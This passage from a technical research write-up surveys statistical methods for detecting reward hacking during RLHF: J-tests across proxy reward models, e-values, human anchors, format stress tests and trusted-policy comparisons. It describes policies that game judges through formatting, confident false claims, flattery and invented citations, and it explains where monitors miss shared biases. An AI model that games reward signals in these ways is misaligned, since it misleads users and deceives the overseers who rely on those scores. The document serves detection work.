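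$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-r_k/\beta}\right)$$

For very large β, this is the average of the K proxies, and as β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score. In between, if the scores are roughly normal, it is close to their average minus 1/(2β) times their variance.

Suppose a policy could learn either of two tricks. The first adds 4 points to one proxy and nothing to the other three. The second adds 1 point to all four. Both raise the average by 1, so training on the average favors neither. Scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a variance of 4, and with β = 2 the variance penalty is 4/4 = 1. The first trick then adds nothing to the reward, while the second still adds 1 point because its scores have no variance. Using the lowest score as the reward has the same effect.

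The J-test can detect the first trick but not the second. The penalty therefore discourages the errors that the test could find and leaves the shared ones as highly rewarded as before. This does not depend on the particular numbers. If the proxies have the same average at the starting policy, any later gap between their average gains must come from disagreements over individual responses, so a penalty that makes those disagreements small also makes J small.

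Penalising disagreement between the proxies can still prevent over-optimisation. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports clear over-optimisation when a policy was trained on the average of several reward models. With a penalty, the disagreement stayed low and the over-optimisation disappeared, as measured by a separate gold reward model. The benefit may be smaller when the proxies share most of their errors. In the audit by Afrin and Shihab, selecting answers with a disagreement penalty gave a correct answer for 13 of 120 mathematics problems, compared with 12 for the plain average.

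Once a penalty is in use, training makes the penalised proxies agree, so their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right. Developers can still run the J-test if they keep at least one proxy out of both the average and the penalty.

### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure for running the test during training draws on the earlier calculations and on studies of reward hacking. It begins with a fixed set of prompts that the policy never trains on, so that changes between checkpoints reflect the policy rather than the prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 fixed prompts in each subject and evaluated the policy every 25 steps. With four proxies and the variances and correlations of the main example, a single test at the 5% level on 300 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a proxy that differs from the others by 0.16. Detecting a difference of 0.10 with the same probability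 takes about 730 prompts.

Before training, developers calibrate the proxies on the starting policy's responses and then freeze the scales. They should draw and save several starting responses for each prompt, because any chance error in the starting scores carries into the gains at every later checkpoint. Rescoring some of the saved responses from time to time takes little work and can show whether a judge has changed. A company might update the model behind a judge halfway through a run, which could create a conflict between proxies that the policy didn't cause.

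At each checkpoint, the current policy generates new responses to the fixed prompts. All the proxies, including those not used in the training objective, score every response.

If the policy writes several responses per prompt, developers should average the scores within each prompt, as before, because skipping this step can cause many false alarms. Suppose the policy writes eight responses per prompt, and the differences between two proxies' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across responses to the same prompt. The variance of the average difference is then 4.5 times what it would be if the responses were independent. Treating them as independent would make J 4.5 times too large, and a 5% test of four sound proxies would reject about 63% of the time.

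Averaging over each prompt's responses doesn't change the test statistic if developers draw the same number of responses for every prompt. Lindon (2026) proves in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* that when all groups of observations have the same layout, the usual test statistic for grouped data equals the one computed from the group averages.

The alarm should go off only if the J-test rejects and the gap between trained and held-out proxies is at least 0.10, the minimum suggested earlier. Developers should then repeat the test on reserve prompts before acting on the result.

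If the proxies still conflict, the next step is to check what the policy has learned. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking how length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) change under optimisation. These measurements do not prove which proxy is wrong, but a sudden rise in confident wording would suggest where to look. If the J-test detects no conflict, the proxies may still share an error, which only outside evidence, such as human audits, can measure.

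### Testing at every checkpoint

A 1,000-step run evaluated every 20 steps has 50 checkpoints. If the tests were independent, a 5% test at each checkpoint would raise at least one false alarm in $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%, of sound runs. Tests that reuse the same prompts and starting responses are correlated, so the actual rate is lower, but it would still be far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among the 50 tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.1%, which raises the threshold on three degrees of freedom from 7.81 to 16.27. The correction keeps the risk for the whole run at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. The four-proxy example, with a J of 13.66, would no longer trigger an alarm. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given conflict at one checkpoint, developers need about twice as many prompts, or roughly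 1,440 for a difference of 0.10.

They can partly avoid that drawback by testing in two stages. They run an ordinary 5% test at each checkpoint and, if it rejects, a second test at the 2% level on new prompts, with new responses from both policies. The second threshold is 9.84. A sound policy's test statistics exceed both thresholds at any one checkpoint with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so the risk of a false alarm over 50 checkpoints is again at most 5%. A sound run would need the second test only two or three times on average. If the first test misses a real conflict, later checkpoints offer another chance to detect it, since over-optimisation usually persists or grows.

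Another option is an *e-value*, a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can therefore reach 20 in at most 5% of samples. Some e-values keep this guarantee even when the analyst checks after every new observation and stops as soon as the result is convincing. Lindon gives one that suits differences between proxies:

$$E=\left(\frac{\phi}{\phi+N}\right)^{q/2}\left(\frac{1+\frac{Q}{N-1}}{1+\frac{\phi}{\phi+N}\cdot\frac{Q}{N-1}}\right)^{N/2}$$

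Here N is the number of prompts, q is the number of independent differences (three if there are four proxies), and Q is almost the same as the centred J-statistic. The analyst chooses φ beforehand, and a smaller φ is better suited to cases where larger conflicts are expected.

With 100 prompts, a Q of 13.66 and φ = 30, the e-value is about 15, which is below the rejection threshold of 20, although the ordinary test rejects. The e-value test requires stronger evidence because it lets the analyst keep adding prompts without raising the false-alarm rate. If the gaps stayed the same, ten more prompts would raise the e-value to about 24 and the test would reject. With an ordinary test, adding prompts until J passed 7.81 would raise the false-alarm rate.

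Lindon's guarantee is exact when the differences are independent and follow the same normal distribution for every prompt. If they are not normal, it holds only approximately, and only if monitoring starts after enough prompts. The formula therefore suits adding prompts at one checkpoint better than following a policy that changes between checkpoints. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (2026) studies tests that require only that each new observation satisfy the same restrictions given all earlier observations. This requirement fits training more closely, because the policy changes in response to earlier scores but sound proxies should still show equal expected gains. Developers could then multiply e-values from successive checkpoints if each checkpoint uses new prompts.

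With fixed prompts, researchers can instead average exact e-values across checkpoints, which is valid under any dependence between them. For 50 planned checkpoints, they would stop once the running total of e-values reached 50 × 20 = 1,000. With 100 prompts and φ = 30, a single checkpoint would need a Q of about 27 to reach that total alone, so the Bonferroni correction is better at detecting a sharp conflict at one checkpoint. But the running total can accumulate evidence from several checkpoints.

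Econometricians have also developed tests for whether moment conditions stop holding at some point in time. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes Hall and Sen's distinction between breaks after which the conditions hold at a new parameter value and breaks after which they hold at no value. During training, a move to a new value is ordinary progress, and the proxies conflict only if no value satisfies the conditions.

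*Online Generalized Method of Moments for Time Series* (Leung, Chan and Shao, 2025) adapts both tests to data that arrive in batches. One test checks whether a single parameter value fits both an earlier batch and a new one, so ordinary progress would trigger it. The other fits each batch separately and adds the two J-statistics. For four proxies, the sum has six degrees of freedom and a threshold of 12.59, and a change in the gain does not affect it.

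Developers gain little from the second test if they already trust the early checkpoint. If J is 2.0 early in training and 9.0 later, the sum of 11.0 is below its threshold, even though the later J alone exceeds its own threshold of 7.81. Treating the sum as chi-square also assumes that the two batches are uncorrelated, so the checkpoints would need separate prompts and separate starting responses. Leung and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows when the break may have occurred, but a policy may begin to exploit a proxy gradually and at any step.

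## What outside evidence can reveal a shared bias?

Developers can detect a bias that every proxy shares by comparing the proxies with an *anchor*, a measurement of the true reward from outside the panel. For instance, human experts can grade a sample of the policy's responses, or software can check final answers exactly. The proxies' scores alone cannot distinguish a shared bias from a real improvement, but an anchor gives a second estimate of the improvement that may not contain the bias.

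Suppose four proxies score 100 prompts, with the same variances and correlations as in the main example, and show gains of 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80. J is only 0.16, so the proxies agree almost perfectly. Experts then grade the same responses and find a gain of 0.60. If the experts are right on average, the gap between the panel's average and theirs estimates the shared bias c:

$$\hat c=\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\bar d_k-\bar d_{\text{anchor}}=0.80-0.60=0.20$$

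Both averages contain the true gain, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the bias, which only the proxies have. If the experts' grades have the same variance as a proxy's scores and the same correlation with them, the gap has a standard error of 0.079. Squaring 0.20/0.079 gives 6.4, which is above the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. The 95% confidence interval for the bias is 0.05 to 0.35.

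The comparison assumes that the experts' average gain is correct, which is the kind of assumption Kiviet asks analysts to state. The proxies' scores can't confirm it, so developers have to defend it with facts about the audit, such as how carefully the experts checked each response and whether they knew which policy had written it.

### How many prompts to audit

A 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias that is 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). The number of prompts that experts need to audit is therefore

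$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{c^2}=\frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{c^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the gap for a single prompt. If the anchor's gain has a variance of 1 and the proxies' average has negligible noise, perhaps because the proxies score thousands of other prompts, σ² is 1. If developers instead compare the anchor with the proxies on the same prompts, as in the example, σ² is 0.625, because some of the variation between prompts affects both sides and cancels.

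| Shared bias | Prompts needed if proxy noise is negligible | Prompts needed if both sides use the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 87 | 54 |
| 0.20 | 196 | 123 |
| 0.10 | 784 | 490 |
| 0.05 | 3,136 | 1,960 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many prompts. Each prompt requires two grades, one for each policy's response, so 87 prompts require 174 grades and 784 require 1,568. At later checkpoints, developers can reuse the grades of the starting policy's responses, which leaves one new grade per prompt.

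The audited prompts should be a random sample. Proxies agree when they share a bias, so auditing only the responses on which they disagree could miss it. Afrin and Shihab similarly warn that filtering out cases of disagreement can remove hard but harmless cases and keep those that every judge gets confidently wrong.

### Why a separate comparison beats a larger J-test

Developers could instead add the anchor to the panel as a fifth proxy and run the J-test on all five. In the example, J is then 6.56, below the threshold of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom, so this test misses a bias that the direct comparison detects.

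The gap between the panel and the anchor contributes 6.40 of the 6.56, and differences among the four proxies contribute the other 0.16. Three of the four degrees of freedom test whether the proxies agree. If the proxies' only fault is a shared bias, including those three just weakens the test.

With 87 audited prompts and negligible proxy noise, the direct comparison has 80% power against a shared bias of 0.30, while the five-way J-test has about 59%. The J-test needs about 133 prompts to reach 80% power, or about 167 if the panel has eight proxies. Adding proxies therefore makes the anchor less effective when developers combine all the comparisons in one J-test.

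The direct comparison is also a difference-in-J test. Subtracting the four-proxy J from the five-way J gives 6.56 − 0.16 = 6.40, the same statistic as the direct comparison. Developers can run the J-test on the proxies to look for conflicts among them, and use this difference to look for a bias they all share.

### How far AI judges can reduce the need for labels

An anchor that developers trust can estimate the true gain by itself, but grading is expensive. One way to save labels is to combine a few true scores with many scores from a judge. The method, called *prediction-powered inference*, starts with the judge's average over a large sample and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labelled items:

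$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the true score, and the second sum covers only the n labelled items. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large that bias is. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate weakly with the true scores.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, the refined method can at best multiply the effective number of labels by

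$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For pass-or-fail scores, no other unbiased method that treats the scoring process as a black box can do better. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades both right and wrong answers with 90% accuracy, then ρ² is 0.39, and even unlimited judge scores reduce the number of labels needed by only 39%.

Their main theorem covers judges that are no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at its task. For such judges ρ² is at most 0.5, so the saving is at most half. The theorem does not cover gains, because they compare two policies. If a similar limit holds for gains, the audit of 87 prompts could shrink to about 44 at best, and the audit of 784 to about 392.

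Measured savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench. Letting a judge express its uncertainty as a probability increased the savings slightly.

Developers can save the most true labels when grading is much easier than doing the task. In the theory, a judge that makes half as many errors as the evaluated model can multiply the effective number of true labels by up to four. But a policy that has become as capable as its judges still needs a substantial number of true labels.

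A judge can also give a policy lower scores as it improves, once the policy is better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions and a group of models that are right whenever the judge is right. When one of these models gets any other question right, it disagrees with the judge, so the best model receives the lowest score. Judges that make the same mistakes could all understate a gain in this way. An anchor would reveal that bias too, as a gap in the opposite direction.

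### When the anchor has the same bias

The direct comparison measures the proxies' bias minus the anchor's. If the proxies overstate the gain by 0.30 and the experts overstate it by 0.20, the expected gap is only 0.10, and the audit needs 784 prompts instead of the 87 it would need if the experts were unbiased. If both overstate the gain by 0.30, adding prompts will not reveal the shared bias.

Human raters are a weak check on biases that reward models have learned from similar raters. Raters might, for example, approve of the same lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated. Having experts check the facts in each response would be a better test.

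Exact verification is less likely to share the judges' biases, but it covers less. For example, software that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem can reveal that a panel has started to pass wrong answers, but not that the panel overrates unclear explanations.

Some anchors described as "ground truth" come partly from AI models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) evaluates judges against "ground truth" quality labels for 54 software directories. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, most of the agreement it reports is therefore between the judges and another model.

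A judge can agree closely with people on a benchmark and still be an unreliable reference for checking other proxies. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that gives the correct pass-or-fail verdict 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's average score by as much as 0.15. The bias is that large when all the errors go in the same direction, and optimisation tends to select for errors in the policy's favour.

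### Using two anchors to check each other

Random noise in an anchor does less harm than bias. If the noise averages to zero, it only makes the estimated gap in gains less precise, and a larger audit can compensate. It does more harm when researchers use the anchor to measure how much error the judges share, because the anchor's noise then looks like shared error.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a second anchor can remove this effect. They measure the panel's error twice, once against each anchor, and take the covariance between the two measurements. The panel's error appears in both, while each anchor's noise appears in only one. In a simulation where the panel's error had a true variance of 0.625, the two approaches gave these estimates:

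| Variance of each anchor's noise | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The correction works only if the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Choosing two learned models from different families may not ensure this. Afrin and Shihab's two outside reward models ranked a correct answer first on 73% and 66% of solvable mathematics problems. But on open-ended prompts their rankings were negatively correlated, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality there, and no exact check was available to identify which.

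They also derive a guarantee for best-of-n selection, which limits how far the selected response's error can rise above the average for its prompt. It requires an upper limit on the variance of the panel's error. To estimate this variance, they take two responses to each of m prompts and compare them using both anchors, then add an allowance for sampling error. With their settings, the allowance is

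$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2m}}$$

The allowance is 0.61 on mathematics problems with m = 80, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. The guarantee was therefore valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, selection method and n tested. Reducing the allowance to 0.017 takes about 100,000 pairs.

That number is far larger than the 87 prompts in the audit calculation because the guarantee must hold for any pattern of errors within the allowed range and requires a precise estimate of a very small variance. The audit tests a difference between averages, using the variance of that difference and a normal approximation.

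### Estimating how contaminated an anchor is

Sunkavalli drops the assumption that any anchor is clean. In this model, each judge's score is the sum of quality, an error shared by all judges, and independent noise. An anchor also measures quality but may contain some of the shared error. Sunkavalli calls the correlation between an anchor's total error and the shared error the anchor's *contamination*.

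Two judges and two anchors are enough to estimate it. Let $v_{JJ}$ be the covariance between the judges, $v_{J1}$ and $v_{J2}$ the covariances of the judges with each anchor, and $v_{12}$ the covariance between the anchors. The variance of quality is then

$$\sigma_q^2=\frac{v_{JJ}\,v_{12}-v_{J1}\,v_{J2}}{v_{JJ}+v_{12}-v_{J1}-v_{J2}}$$

Subtracting this from $v_{J1}$ or $v_{J2}$ leaves the covariance between that anchor and the judges' shared error.

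Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the judges' shared error has a variance of 0.8. Anchor 1 contains a quarter of that error and anchor 2 contains half. The covariance is 1.8 between the judges, 1.2 between a judge and anchor 1, 1.4 between a judge and anchor 2, and 1.1 between the anchors. The formula gives 0.30/0.30 = 1, the correct variance of quality. The anchors' covariances with the shared error are therefore 0.2 and 0.4. An analyst who wrongly trusted anchor 1 would take 1.2 as the variance of quality and estimate anchor 2's covariance with the shared error as 0.2, half the true value.

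In Sunkavalli's simulations, one anchor had a contamination of 0.5, and the analyst estimated it by treating a second anchor as clean. As the second anchor's contamination rose from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.41, 0.27 and 0.00, at which point the first anchor looked clean. The new formula gave 0.50 throughout.

The formula fails if an anchor contains all of the judges' shared error, because the anchor is then just another judge. If this were true of anchor 1 in the example, the numerator and denominator would both be zero. The estimate becomes erratic near this point. In simulations with 40,000 items, its standard deviation grew from 0.004 to 0.061 as the contamination rose from 0.98 to 0.99.

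No real panel has yet qualified for the method, because it requires equal covariances between all the judges, and neither of Sunkavalli's two panels met that condition. To see what would happen anyway, Sunkavalli built artificial anchors with known contamination and applied the formula to the six AI judges:

| True contamination | Estimate from raw scores | Estimate after calibration |
|---|---|---|
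| 0.0 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.03 | 0.56 |

The raw estimates are useless, and one exceeds 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Calibration put the anchors in the right order, but it used the correct answers to measure how each judge responds to quality. Developers who need the method wouldn't have those answers. Even after calibration, the interval for the middle anchor ran from −0.56 to 0.71, so the data could not distinguish it from a clean anchor.

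Short rating scales can also make contamination impossible to estimate. If the judges and anchors all use scales such as 1 to 5, and the analyst treats the ratings only as ordered categories, the same data can fit a contamination of 0.30 or 0.80. Adding more anchors of the same type doesn't help. Having at least three anchors that use a continuous scale makes estimation possible again, but with six judges and 4,000 items, the estimates still had standard deviations of about 0.1.

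Even a qualifying panel would not fully validate an anchor for comparing gains. The formula uses covariances, so an error that is the same for every response does not affect it. Developers could pool responses from the starting and current policies, so that a bias towards the current policy becomes variation between responses. But if each policy supplied half the responses, a bias of 0.30 would add only 0.0225 to the variance of the scores, compared with 0.8 for the shared error in the example.

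### Changing a feature while holding the content fixed

Developers can test for some shared biases without knowing how good any response is. They rewrite a response so that its quality stays the same but a feature such as formatting changes, and then score both versions. If T(y) is the rewritten version of response y, a sound proxy should satisfy

$$E\left[r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,T(y))\right]=0$$

Because this condition contains no unknown gain, estimation uses up none of the conditions, and a bias of the same size in every proxy cannot cancel. If all four proxies score the bulleted version 0.20 higher than the plain one, each violates its condition.

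Developers could measure how much of a gain comes from formatting by rewriting both policies' responses as plain paragraphs and computing the gains again. If the panel's gain fell from 0.80 to 0.55, formatting would account for 0.25 of the 0.80.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested a related design on judges that choose the better of two answers. They wrote each answer in a terse version and a longer one that made the same claims with empty elaboration. Unless the analysis linked the two versions, no number of comparisons could separate the judges' bias toward elaboration from real quality. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the bias. Once the analysis assumed that both versions were equal in quality, the same kind of data determined the size of the bias.

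When two versions had equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer one every time. The bias was large in several cheap judges and hardly visible in the strongest judges, though Xu and colleagues tested the strongest on only one to three sets of answers each. A panel that mixed the two kinds might therefore be biased unevenly enough for the ordinary J-test to detect, but a panel of only cheap judges might not.

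Whether a preference is a bias depends on the task. On one set from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes attractive but worse answers, a judge's agreement with human labels rose from 58% to 86% after researchers used the human labels to fit a correction for length and format. On a set of news summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and the method found 52% of the best summaries without a length correction and 43% with one.

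Xu and colleagues use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. With at least ten labels, their rule never applied one where length was a legitimate sign of quality, although their sample of 60 sets can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%. With 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases that needed one. Stress tests and anchors work well together because the rewriting measures the preference and the anchor shows whether people share it.

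### Evaluator stress tests during training

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned controlled rewriting into an alarm. For each response, their method makes five versions with different formatting and the same content, and five with similar formatting and changed content. It then calculates how much of the judge's score depends on format:

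$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}}+\Delta_{\text{content}}+\epsilon}$$

Each Δ is the average fall in score after one kind of change, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method flags a response if G is above the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.6. For one legitimate improvement, the two falls were 0.08 and 0.15, so G was 0.35.

The ratio is less reliable when one of the falls is negative, which means the change raised the score. If the format fall is 0.10 and the content fall is −0.15, G is −2 and the method doesn't flag the response, even though its format raised the score and its content lowered it. Developers should also look at the two falls separately.

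Automatic checks reject rewrites that change the meaning too much, but they are imperfect. People judged 87% of a sample of rewrites equivalent to the originals. If a rewrite accidentally makes an answer worse, a sound proxy will lower its score and appear biased.

The researchers fine-tuned models in 32 settings, covering four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges. Human raters labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. The full system combined the stress test with a check on the model's reasoning and the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. Of the cases it flagged, 74.2% were real gaming, and it detected 78.6% of all gaming. It typically flagged gaming three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

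The results for separate components show which biases each can find:

| Kind of gaming | Found by the stress test | Found by tracking correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting format | 76% | 48% |
| Confident false claims | 14% | 70% |
| Flattering agreement with the user | 12% | 67% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% |

A stress test can reveal a bias that all the proxies share if someone has thought of the relevant feature and can change it without changing the response's quality. It doesn't help with false claims that every judge accepts, because reformatting a claim doesn't make it any truer or less convincing. Tracking the proxies' correlation with human scores finds many of these cases, but it needs those scores, so it is another use of an anchor. It also misses a bias that raises every response's score by the same amount, which the gap in average gains would reveal.

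Akter and colleagues also report results from games and simulated control tasks, where 78.4% of the cases they flagged were real and they found 81.7% of all real cases. These figures are weak evidence of how the method would perform when nobody observes the true reward. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had reported the same two percentages for a set of six detectors, at least two of which used the true reward directly.

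### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

An older approach is to examine the policy's behaviour instead of the proxies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in several simulated environments. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once a policy was large enough. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, small policies let a car merge onto a motorway. Larger ones kept it waiting at the entrance, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

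To detect such changes, they chose a smaller, trusted policy whose behaviour people had found acceptable. They ran the unknown policy and calculated at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. A large difference suggested that the unknown policy had found a way to exploit the reward.

They tested three versions on policies for traffic control and for managing an epidemic. They scored each version by the probability that it gave a harmful policy a higher distance than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every version fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The version that averaged one common distance measure over time scored 89% on one traffic task but only 45% on the epidemic task. Another, which used the range of the distances, scored 88% on the epidemic task but only 57% on one traffic task.

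The method uses no reward scores, so a bias shared by every proxy can't stop it from detecting a change in behaviour. However, it can miss faults that the trusted policy already has, and it can't distinguish a harmful change from an improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, distance alone would not have shown when the gold score had peaked.
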